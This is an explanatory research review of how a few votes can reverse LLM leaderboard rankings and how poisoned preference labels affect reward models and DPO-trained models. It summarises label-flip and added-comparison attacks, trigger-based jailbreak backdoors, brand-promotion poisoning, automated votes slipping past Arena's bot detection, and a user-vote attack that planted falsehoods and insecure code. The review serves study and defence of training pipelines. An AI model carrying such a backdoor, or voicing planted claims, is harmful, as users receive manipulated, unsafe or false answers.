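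Lower positions on Chatbot Arena were also unstable. Removing three votes changed which model ranked fifth, and removing one swapped the models in 10th and 11th place. Changing which models were in the top three required removing 29 votes. In every case, the removed votes involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

Replacing people with AI judges did not reliably make rankings harder to overturn. On Chatbot Arena, the AI-judged rankings were slightly harder to overturn than those based on human votes at four of the five cut-offs tested, and slightly easier at the other. On MT-bench, the AI-judged rankings were easier to overturn at all three cut-offs.

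Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is stable because of its expert judges and discriminating questions. Its 58 human judges were mostly graduate students, and its 80 carefully written questions test abilities such as mathematics and reasoning. The results from AI judges are a partial check on this explanation. They involved no human expertise, yet changing the MT-bench ranking still required removing 1.7% of the votes. This suggests that the stability comes more from the questions, or the models being compared, than from the human judges. MT-bench covers only six models, compared with 64 on Chatbot Arena, so fewer close rivals can change places.

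The sports results suggest that close competition matters more than careless judging. The winner of a basketball game doesn't depend on a rater's judgment, yet removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changes the top team. Huang and colleagues attribute this to small gaps between the best teams. They also tested the idea on Chatbot Arena by deleting every match that involved the second-placed model, which left the leader further ahead of its nearest rival. Changing first place then required removing 38 votes instead of two. With the second- to fifth-placed models all deleted, it required removing 63, about thirty times the original number but still only about 0.1% of the dataset.

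### How firm the counts are

The exact numbers depend on analytical choices, such as how to treat ties. In the first version of the study, Huang and colleagues discarded ties instead of counting them as half a win for each model. They then had to remove nine of 39,716 votes to change first place on Chatbot Arena, and 83 of 2,575 on MT-bench. (MIT News gives the older MT-bench figure beside the newer one for Chatbot Arena.) The leader had won 55% of its direct matches against the runner-up, but overall scores also depend on how each model does against the others.

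Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven of the nine datasets. Their result matched Huang's on MT-bench, at 92 removals, but differed on Chatbot Arena, where they needed five, and on Webdev Arena, where they needed 179 to Huang's 18. Both teams count ties in the same way. If they also prepared the data the same way, then 18 removals are enough on Webdev Arena, because an exact refit confirmed that result, and the later search missed that set of votes. Given how much the Webdev figures differ, these counts should not be read as precise measurements of robustness.

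Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried label flips, which reverse the recorded winner of a vote. Three flips changed first place on Chatbot Arena, as did 12 on Webdev Arena and 46 on MT-bench. Flips are more powerful than removals because, in the formula, removing a vote takes away only its residual, which is about 0.5 when two models are evenly matched, while flipping it always changes the total by 1. For an upset with a residual of 0.88, removing the vote has most of the effect of flipping it.

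A harder test requires the lower-ranked model to end up far enough ahead that the two models' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. In the Chatbot Arena data, for example, removing two votes was enough to reverse the order of the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but putting the lower one clearly ahead required removing 19.

### What a two-vote reversal means

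If two models are almost equally good, it hardly matters which ranks first. A company that chose the runner-up on Chatbot Arena would have lost almost nothing in expected quality. Broderick concludes in MIT News that when a model's lead depends on a few votes, one cannot assume it will consistently outperform the other models in use. That is right, but it would also be true if the ranking were perfectly accurate and the top two models differed only slightly.

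Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a high rank brings substantial promotional benefits. A tiny difference in score can therefore have commercial consequences out of proportion to any difference in quality.

Worst-case removal is also a poor guide to the effect of random removal. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 at a time, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1% at random, it stayed first 97% of the time. In the other eight datasets, the top model stayed first after every random deletion of 1%.

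The trials on Chatbot Arena also show that the lead was small. If the votes are independent, survival rates of 77% and 97% both imply a lead of less than a tenth of its standard error, the typical amount an estimate varies between random samples. The two GPT-4 previews were tied by ordinary statistical standards. The two-vote reversal demonstrates this vividly, but a confidence interval would also have shown it.

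Chatbot Arena publishes such intervals, calculated with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws votes at random from the dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new dataset as large as the original. It then fits the scores again and repeats the process many times. A model's interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores. On the leaderboard, a model ranks below another only if their intervals do not overlap, so several models can share first place.

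Bootstrap intervals estimate how much the scores would vary if the site had collected a different random batch of votes from the same kinds of users. They don't show whether a result depends on a handful of votes that happen to be wrong. They also don't correct a bias that most voters share, because every resampled dataset contains it. Finally, they assume that votes are independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that nothing in the public Arena data identifies the voters, and one person may have cast many votes. Fifty votes from one person contain less information than fifty votes from different people, but the bootstrap treats them alike and can make the intervals too narrow.

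Worst-case removal is more informative when a lead is statistically significant. If model A beats model B in 50,400 of 100,000 direct votes, its lead is about 2.5 times the standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Yet deleting 801 of A's wins, or 0.8% of the data, reverses it. With 400,000 votes and the same win rate, the standard error would be half as large relative to the lead, but deleting 0.8% of the votes would still reverse the ranking.

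Broderick and colleagues proved more generally that the share of data one must remove to overturn a result depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in individual observations. Collecting more data of the same kind shrinks the standard error but not that noise, so a large sample can give a precise estimate that removing a small share of the data would still overturn. They recommend treating such a result as less likely to hold in a slightly different population rather than discarding it.

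When two models compete, the removal test measures the size of the majority, and a majority of 50.4% is small however many people voted. The test is more informative when many models compete, because some votes then have much more influence than others, and counting wins cannot identify the decisive ones.

Huang and colleagues also applied the removal test to the bootstrap rankings. Removing 29 votes changed the group of models sharing first place on Chatbot Arena, and removing 25 did so on Search Arena. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because they include cases where another model only joined the top group. A few votes can still change the published ranking when it includes intervals.

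### Added votes and careless votes

False votes and careless votes are more realistic threats to a leaderboard than deletion of the most influential votes, which no operator sets out to do. Reversing a ranking with false or careless votes usually takes many more votes than worst-case removal does.

Min and colleagues simulated dishonest voting by adding votes to a record of about 1.7 million past Chatbot Arena votes. Hundreds of added votes were enough to raise a chosen model's rank. An attacker has less freedom than a researcher with the full dataset, who can remove exactly the votes that most affect the ranking. The site chooses which models appear and hides their names, so someone trying to promote one model must first work out which answers came from it. Any given model appears in only about 1% of matches, but votes on other matches can also help, because every model's score depends on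 the results of all matches.

Chatbot Arena's defences against this include bot detection, limits on votes from one internet address and checks for malicious users (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). In October 2024, however, Zhao, Rush and Goyal got automated votes past the bot detection, casting only ties to avoid distorting the ranking (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024).

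To study careless voting, Zhao and colleagues replaced a share of the votes in the public Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% of the votes random, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. This meant replacing more than 5,000 votes, while Huang and colleagues removed two. Random votes shift the ranking in both directions and largely cancel out, whereas worst-case removal selects votes that all shift it the same way. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, which made their ranks easier to disturb. Zhao and colleagues stress that nobody knows what share of real visitors vote carelessly.

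Careless votes are hard to filter out because they resemble honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students, with clear instructions and unlimited time, to rate answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve the education system. On most qualities, even these raters agreed little more than they would have by chance, and sometimes less.

Rankings can also shift without any bad votes, as might happen when a site retires a model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed one well-connected model and all its matches, which made up 6.2% of the Chatbot Arena data. Twenty-eight other models changed position, some by as many as ten places.

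### From rankings to fine-tuned models

Huang and colleagues tested rankings; they didn't train a reward model or change the behaviour of any language model. In MIT News, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who was not involved in the study, connected the result with fine-tuning. She suggested that seeing how few preferences could change a model's behaviour might lead to better ways of collecting them. That is reasonable to study, but the leaderboard experiments did not test it.

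Reward models commonly learn from the same Bradley-Terry formula used to rank models. A label that contradicts a reward model's current scores produces a large residual and changes its weights more than one that confirms them. But a ranking, unlike a reward model, exaggerates small changes. If two models' scores differ by a thousandth of a unit, a slightly larger change is enough to swap their places. The same change in the reward for two answers would normally make a language model only slightly more likely to write one of them.

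The Chatbot Arena dataset has 57,477 votes to determine 64 scores, so each model takes part in about 1,800 matches on average. A reward model, by contrast, can have billions of weights and is often trained on only one vote per pair of answers, so the effect of a mistaken label depends largely on the labels for similar prompts.

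## How far can one label move a fine-tuned model?

One label's effect on a fine-tuned model depends on the size of the weight update it contributes and on how much the other labels' updates offset it. For DPO, a short calculation gives the size of the label's own update.

### The push from one comparison

Let q measure how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model did:

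q = log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The DPO loss for the comparison is then −log σ(βq). Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, written ∇, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The reference model is frozen, so only the language model's own probabilities contribute:

gradient = −β · σ(−βq) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−βq) scales the update. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when q is zero. It is 0.88 if the model has moved against the label so that βq is −2, and 0.12 if the model has moved the same distance towards the label, so that βq is 2. The ratio between these last two values is again about 7.4, and the factor plays the same role as the residual on a leaderboard.

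With β at 0.1, a βq of 2 means that the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Small changes to each token can produce a factor this large, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces that a model writes one at a time. Making each token in a 200-token answer about 10% more likely is almost enough.

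The label's effect also depends on the part in square brackets. If two answers are nearly identical, their gradients almost cancel, so the label has little effect whichever answer it favours. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and less on that of the rejected ones. A mistaken label therefore puts the worse answer in the position where quality matters more.

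A label can push the model strongly without being informative. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes choosing training pairs by the size of βq. But a difficult pair with a correct label and an easy pair with a wrong one can have the same βq, and the formula then gives both labels the same push.

### What a flipped label changes

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out what happens to the gradient when someone flips a label. Let o be +1 if the label favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second, and let q now compare the first answer with the second. The gradient is −oβσ(−oβq)∇q before the flip and oβσ(oβq)∇q after it. Since σ(t) and σ(−t) always add up to 1, the difference is simply

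change in gradient = oβ∇q

Flipping a label changes the push on the model by a total of 1, whether or not the model agrees with the label. If the model agrees and the factor is 0.12, the flip removes a push of 0.12 and adds one of 0.88 in the opposite direction. The two amounts are swapped if the model disagrees and the factor is 0.88.

Their main theorem concerns log-linear policies. A policy assigns probabilities to possible answers. In a log-linear policy, each prompt-answer pair has a fixed list of numerical features, ψ, and training learns only one weight per feature. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to the weighted sum of its features. Here ∇q equals Δψ, the difference between the two answers' features, so flipping a label shifts the gradient by oβΔψ. This shift is the same at every stage of training, whatever the other labels are.

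A fixed shift makes it possible to count flips. Suppose an attacker wants training to end at a particular set of weights. Training ends where the total gradient is zero. Let g be the gradient of the unaltered dataset's loss at the attacker's target, which measures how hard the honest labels pull away from it. The flips have to cancel g. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature list has a length greater than 1, so two lists differ by at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. Therefore

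number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If ‖g‖ is 2 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 10 flips. If the attacker can tolerate a remaining gradient of length 0.5, the minimum falls to 8.

The ten-flip figure assumes a ‖g‖ of only 2, which means that the honest labels nearly cancel at the target, for instance because the target is close to where training would have ended anyway. The number can be much higher. Suppose 1,000 comparisons all favour the same kind of answer, with features as different as the assumption allows, and the attacker wants the model to stay exactly like the reference. Each label then contributes 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 to ‖g‖, for a total of 100, and the formula requires 500 flips, enough to split the labels evenly.

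Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β reduces the effect of each flip, so cancelling a given g may take more flips. But β also multiplies the effect of every honest label, so lowering it generally shrinks g too. Lowering β alone is therefore not much of a defence.

### What a robustness certificate asserts

The lower bound assumes that all the flips push in exactly the right direction. Flips on unrelated comparisons push in different directions and add up to less. Yang and colleagues use this to derive a robustness certificate, a condition that rules out every attack with K or fewer flips:

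(‖g‖ − ε)² > B² · (K + μK(K − 1))

B is the largest shift a single flip can cause, and ε is the gradient the attacker can tolerate at the target. μ measures how closely the two most similar shifts in the dataset align, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel).

With ‖g‖ at 2, B at 0.2 and no tolerance, a μ of 1 rules out attacks with up to 9 flips, in line with the simpler bound. A μ of 0.1 rules out up to 27, and a μ of 0 up to 99. Varied comparisons can make a targeted attack require many more flips. However, μ depends on the most similar pair in the dataset, so just two near-duplicate comparisons can bring it close to 1.

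A dataset can fail the condition without being vulnerable, because there may still be no set of K flips that produces the target model. Passing the condition rules out only attacks that aim for that target with at most K flips. An attacker who would accept a different bad model, or who adds new comparisons, might still succeed.

### Why the counts do not apply to neural networks

The formula for the change in gradient, oβ∇q, holds for any model trained with gradients. In a neural network, though, ∇q changes as the weights change, so a flip has no fixed effect. Yang and colleagues describe three resulting difficulties. First, calculating each change in gradient requires a separate pass through the network. Second, flips that cancel the gradient at the target make the target a point where training could stop, but a network may have many such points, and training may end at another. Third, a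 small remaining gradient no longer guarantees that the trained model will be close to the target.

The limit of 2β per flip also no longer holds, because a network's gradients can be longer than the theorem assumes features to be. Developers also commonly stop after one pass through the data, before the gradient reaches zero. In RLHF, a flip changes the reward model's gradient in a similar way, but the effect on the language model depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

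So the figure of ten flips is not an estimate for a chatbot. Yang and colleagues' test on real comparisons used a log-linear policy with features from a small, frozen language model. Flipping seven of 50 labels and retraining moved the policy by 0.224, out of a maximum of 2. This confirms that the chosen flips change the trained policy, but they made up 14% of the labels.

### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

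An attacker who cannot alter existing labels may be able to add new ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many comparisons an attacker would need to add to force a log-linear policy close to a chosen target. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows everything about the training process and can write answers with whatever features the attack requires.

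For DPO, they proved that an attacker needs at most a number of examples roughly proportional to the size of the original dataset, so fewer might be enough. They also proved a lower limit, but it subtracts the size of the existing dataset. For a large dataset the limit can be negative, and then it doesn't rule out any attack. Yang and colleagues cite the work as showing that the number of examples an attacker needs grows in proportion to the dataset, which doesn't follow from these limits.

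An attacker who wants to move the whole policy a given distance plausibly needs a certain share of the data rather than a fixed number of examples. If a dataset doubles in size with the same mix of opinions, the honest labels' pull away from the attacker's target roughly doubles. Each comparison the attacker adds can offset only a limited amount of that pull, as long as features have a limited length.

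Nika and colleagues also conclude that the further the target is from the reference model, the more DPO resists the attack relative to RLHF. This conclusion depends on the same lower limit, so it is informative only when the dataset is small or the target is very far away.

### When a subject has few labels

If a label's influence depends on its share of the data, the relevant share may be of a small part of the dataset. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, of which 40 concern tenancy law. In each of the 40, one answer explains the rule and the other only tells the user to see a lawyer. Raters prefer the explanation 25 times and the referral 15 times. Flipping six of the 25 labels that favor the explanation changes the split to 19 against 21, so the majority now favors the referral, although 99.994% of the labels in the full dataset are unchanged.

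If the model learned about tenancy questions from these 40 labels alone, its behaviour could change a great deal. A 25 to 15 split corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.51 in favour of the explanation. With β at 0.1, the ideal DPO solution would make the odds of an explanation about 165 times those in the reference model. After six flips the gap is −0.10, and the odds would be about a third of the reference model's. Five flips would have produced a tie and left the odds unchanged. Reversing the majority by deleting labels would take 11 deletions, so deletion is less powerful than flipping here, as it is on a leaderboard.

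The original majority was not very secure either. If people in general were evenly divided, 40 votes would still split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. Some careless votes are also likely among 40. If all disagreement between InstructGPT's raters had been error, about one vote in six would have been wrong, which is six or seven votes in 40. Six mistakes would reverse this result only if they all favoured the referral. A single rater with a strong habit, or one misleading instruction, could produce that pattern more easily than chance.

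The other 99,960 comparisons also affect tenancy answers, because all the comparisons update the same weights. If 1,000 of them concern other legal questions and favour explanations by 700 to 300, they may well keep the model explaining the rules even after the six flips. The flips certainly reverse the majority among the tenancy comparisons, but we would have to train the model to find out whether they also reverse its behaviour.

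### Near-certain preferences and untested comparisons

Labels can also affect the predicted preference between two responses that nobody has compared. In the Bradley-Terry model, the scores that explain how responses A and B each compare with C also determine how A compares with B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that when the known preferences are close to 0% or 100%, small changes in them can greatly change the inferred preference.

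The reason is easiest to see in odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under Bradley-Terry,

odds(A beats B) = odds(A beats C) × odds(C beats B)

In their example, A beats C with a probability of 0.99, so the odds are 99. C beats B with a probability of 0.02, so the odds are 1 to 49. The product is about 2, which gives A a 67% chance of beating B. The researchers then vary the first probability by about 1%:

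| Chance that A beats C | Chance that C beats B | Inferred chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.995 |

The paper reports 0.96 for the last case, but its formula gives 0.995. The model assigns a probability near 1 to A over C in every case, but its preference between A and B can be evenly split or nearly certain. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 51% requires a change of only 0.04 in the score gap, while raising it from 99% to 99.99% requires doubling the gap from 4.6 to 9.2.

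One label can cause such a change. Suppose the 0.99 came from 100 votes, with 99 for A and one for C. Flipping one of A's votes gives 98 to 2, and the inferred chance that A beats B falls from 67% to 50%. Deleting the vote for C leaves 99 to 0. The best-fitting gap between the scores of A and C is then infinite, and the inferred chance that A beats B rises to 100% unless something else in training limits the scores.

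In this example, A and B are both far better than C, and the only evidence about which of them is better comes from how often each beats C. A preference dataset can have the same weakness if it mostly pairs good answers with terrible ones. A few direct comparisons would help considerably. If 100 votes compare A with C and another 100 compare B with C, then by the usual large-sample approximation, the 200 votes together contain about as much information on A against B as three direct votes would.

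Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether language models trained with DPO show similar sensitivity. They created datasets of questions about which of two animals the model prefers, chosen from dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples comparing them. The second beat the third in anywhere from 0 to 100% of their comparisons, varied across datasets in steps of five percentage points. No example compared the first with the third. They did this for all six orderings of the animals, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times on each dataset, and asked each trained model for its preferences 200 times. They repeated the experiment with zephyr-7b-alpha.

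In both models, fairly small changes in the training mix could move learned preferences from near 0 to near 100%. When Xu and Kankanhalli lowered the first preference to 50% in Llama's data, the learned preferences were less sensitive, as the theory predicts. But some jumps occurred where the theory does not predict them. They suggest that the models' existing biases or difficulties in training may be responsible. DPO itself may be another cause. The experiment set β to 0.1, and at that value the ideal solution turns a 55% majority into odds more than seven times those of the reference model, so some steep changes would be expected even for pairs that the dataset covers directly. The smallest step in the experiment changed 5% of the labels on one pair of animals, so it did not test the effect of a single label.

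Real reward models do produce near-certain preferences, though how often depends on the model. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the preferred answer at least a 99% chance of winning in 21% of 8,552 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data. A much smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in 2%.

The researchers also found a case in which the NVIDIA model ranked a harmful answer above a refusal. A user had asked for a poison that would make someone ill. The reply "Why do you want to know this?" had a 95% chance of beating a short answer that suggested poisonous herbs. When the researchers added a sentence to the reply saying the assistant was not sure it wanted to tell the user, the chance fell to 44%. Against a longer harmful answer, the same edit lowered it only from 99.9% to 98.2%.

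The reward model scored two similar refusals 3.3 points apart. Most of this difference was not visible when each refusal was compared with an answer that scored far lower, but it was clear when they were compared with one that scored closer to them. This is a real fault, but the demonstration did not change any training labels.

### Estimating influence in trained models

The direct way to measure one label's influence is to train the model with and without it. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which applies influence estimates to DPO, notes that doing this for every label requires one training run per label plus one on the full dataset. For 15,000 labels that would be 15,001 runs, so researchers instead approximate each label's influence with the kind of method used to identify influential votes on a leaderboard.

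Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They estimated how each training label affects the loss on a separate set of trusted comparisons:

influence = −∇L_trusted · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_label

∇ℓ_label is the gradient of the loss on the label, and ∇L_trusted is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. H is again the curvature of the total training loss. A positive result means giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set.

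Scale is the main obstacle. The team trained only a small add-on to the model, but even this had 42 million weights, so H would have 42 million rows and columns. They approximated its inverse and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reduced computation by limiting its data to about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and discarding the posts they summarised.

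Min, Lee and colleagues did not compare their estimates with exact retraining, which would have required too much computation, and they warn that the error may grow with the size of the model. Their estimates are therefore more useful for ranking labels than for determining how far any one label moves the model.

To test the ranking, the team took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. The trusted set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also concise. A flipped label received a more harmful score than an unaltered one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 71% in a second test, where they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. Other methods that scored each label reached about 60%.

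Reversing some of the labels with the most harmful scores and retraining the reward model improved its accuracy on the trusted sets. This is evidence that a small group of labels can change a reward model, but the test favoured finding an improvement because the researchers had used the same trusted sets to choose the labels. They did not train a language model with the corrected rewards.

The trusted set largely determines which labels appear harmful. Fifty trusted comparisons that resembled the training data were enough to detect the flipped labels, but performance fell to 62% when the team took the trusted set from HelpSteer2 instead. A trusted set that favors short answers will also make an honest vote for a long answer look harmful, even if the rater had good reasons for it.

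The team then searched the original Anthropic data, without any artificial flips. Human reviewers examined the 100 labels with the most harmful influence scores and judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. They judged 38 of the others to be correct and 15 to be ties, so deleting labels by influence score alone would have discarded almost as many correct labels as wrong ones.

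## What have tests with small amounts of false feedback shown?

The formulas for a single label cannot be used to predict how a neural network will respond to a few hundred false ones, so researchers test this directly. They put false feedback into a preference dataset, train a model on it and compare it with one trained on the clean data. Most of these experiments use a trigger, a word or phrase added to the prompt, to try to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when the trigger appears and seem normal otherwise. A trigger makes poisoning easier because the clean data contains no preference labels for prompts that include it.

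These tests concern only training that uses outside votes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses no such votes, so false votes cannot affect it. Someone who supplies the answers may still be able to poison that kind of training.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who votes for the more harmful answer whenever a prompt contains a trigger. They altered part of Anthropic's harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 comparisons, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

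Altering 212 comparisons (0.5%) misled the smaller reward model. With the trigger present, it scored the safer answer higher in 42.5% of test pairs, down from 73.3%. According to *SAFER* (2025), other researchers have since manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of preference labels.

The language model was much harder to change. It began to give harmful answers to triggered prompts only when 5% of the comparisons, more than 2,000, were false. Rando and Tramèr point out that an annotator can mislead the reward model but cannot write or label the answers that the language model produces during reinforcement learning. False labels on 3% of the comparisons were enough if reinforcement learning ran for two passes instead of one, or if all the false labels concerned a single topic, murder. The backdoor trained on that topic worked well there but spread little to others.

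An attack can also work without a trigger. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to favour longer answers. The resulting model, based on LLaMA-7B, wrote a longer answer than a cleanly trained one on 73.1% of test prompts, where about 50% would mean no difference. Its answers averaged 86 tokens instead of 63. The team had selected those labels carefully; when they selected labels more randomly, the model wrote longer answers on only 57.1% of prompts. Flipping 1% of the labels did not work with either method, and the careful method needed at least 3%, which would be nearly 10,000 of the roughly 330,000 comparisons in the full dataset.

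Yang and colleagues note that an attacker who only flips labels is limited to answers already in the dataset. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead added new comparisons to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They added 3,500 pairs (1%) to a dataset built from Reddit votes and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to Anthropic's helpfulness data, then trained the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 XXL.

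The team counted 18 of its 24 tests as successes, meaning that the intended mentions became more common during training and ended up in at least 10% of answers. In 10 of the 12 tests of favourable mentions, the share reached at least 95%. The figure of 1% understates how much the team changed, because the planted answers also made up 5.1% of the examples that the model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. When the team used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned model's answers, the reward model picked few with the planted mentions unless most of the answers contained them.

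DPO has no separate reward model for an attacker to mislead first. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr. With a trigger, falsifying a random 4% to 5% of the labels made the models harmful. Falsifying 0.5% was enough when the researchers selected the labels with the help of a model already trained on the clean data.

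This low figure depends on repeated training. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected labels, almost the same as with 4% random ones (3.43). After two passes, the rating with selected labels was 2.09, barely higher than the 1.99 with the same number of random ones. Developers usually make only one pass. The best labels to flip also differed between models, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two. Without a trigger, the attack needed about 25% of the labels, even when they were selected.

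Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 models under the same conditions. They altered 3% of Anthropic's data so that a trigger would make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, then trained the models with DPO. Averaged over the four targets, mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by about 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The rise was 67 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 12 points in the 13-billion-parameter version, but in the Qwen 2.5 family it grew from 8 points at half a billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion. In a second test, they altered 5% of another dataset, UltraFeedback, to make triggered answers worse, which reduced helpfulness much more than honesty.

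The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. For Llama-3-8B, the result for Tesla went from 6 points to 97 when only the trigger changed, so a percentage from any one of these experiments is not a general threshold for poisoning.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of false data, and concluded that even a minimal amount can substantially change behaviour. Their own fitted curves point the other way. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the fit is

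log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the share of false data. With no false data, this gives mentions in 0.06% of answers. A share of 0.1% raises the figure only to 0.07%, 1% raises it to 0.25%, and 3% to about 4.5%. The curve is steep, but at low shares it multiplies a tiny number by a small factor.

### A user who can only write prompts and vote

In most of these experiments, the attacker had powers that a chatbot user lacks, such as writing the answers or choosing which stored labels to flip. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) simulated a single user who could only write prompts and rate the model's answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The user's prompts sometimes led the model to produce a false statement, and the user gave it a thumbs-up when it appeared.

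These votes came from a program rather than people, and the public UltraFeedback dataset stood in for everyone else's honest feedback. The main results come from Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model. The team trained it with KTO, the method that learns from single ratings instead of pairs, and cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-5 also produced the planted statements 43% of the time when prompted, but the team did not train it on the votes.

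The false feedback promoted false financial news, code that skips checking whether a website is genuine, and the claim that an invented animal exists. In multiple-choice tests, each model picked between a planted option and a sound one. In open-ended tests, the model wrote its own answer, and GPT-4o judged whether it contained the planted content.

| Content and training method | False examples | Picks the planted option | Writes it unprompted |
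|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Mostly no change |
| False news, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, up from 34% | Mostly no change |
| False news, KTO | 100 alongside 10,000 honest ones | 73%, up from 34% | – |
| Insecure code, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |
| Preliminary run with more false data | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |

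The two figures for the invented animal come from two versions of the attack. The higher figure is from the version in which the user's prompts were more like the later test questions.

A model guessing between two options would pick the planted one half the time, so at 51% the model had lost its preference for the true statement but did not yet prefer the false one. At 65%, and in both news tests, it leaned towards the falsehood. It may have done so partly because it recognized familiar wording, since the paper's appendix lists the same file of false statements as a source for both training and testing.

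The false votes did little visible damage to the model's general performance. On TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on claims about the invented animal still scored around 60%. A developer who checked only a benchmark like this would probably not notice the problem.

### Why a model may choose a false claim but not repeat it

The attack usually failed on open questions, which are mostly what users ask chatbots. Hillel and colleagues trained models on datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them false. Even with these larger amounts of false feedback, the models answered open questions about invented entities and the news much as they had before.

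The preliminary run with 5,000 false examples produced planted content in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues take this as a sign that enough false feedback would overcome what the model learned in pretraining. The result is weak support for that claim because the run raised both the number of false examples and their share of the dataset, which reached half. It also does not show that a small amount of feedback can change open-ended answers of this kind.

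In another experiment, the researchers put the false answers to plain questions directly into the training data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then picked the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference-based fine-tuning can therefore teach this model to state a false claim in its own answers. The main obstacle for users was that the falsehood transferred poorly from the unusual prompts they must rely on to the questions that other people ask.

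*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap under DPO, with 10% of the training pairs poisoned. After training, a Pythia model preferred the planted answer in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But on new prompts, the Pythia model produced the planted behaviour only 30% of the time, and the Qwen model only 7%.

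One explanation in that paper is that DPO rewards a model for making the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one, even if both remain unlikely. Suppose training raises the probability of a planted answer from one in a billion to one in a million, while the probability of the rejected answer falls to one in ten million. The model then prefers the planted answer by ten to one but will almost never write it. Another, simpler source of the reported gap is that the preference figures cover pairs from training, while the behaviour figures cover new prompts.

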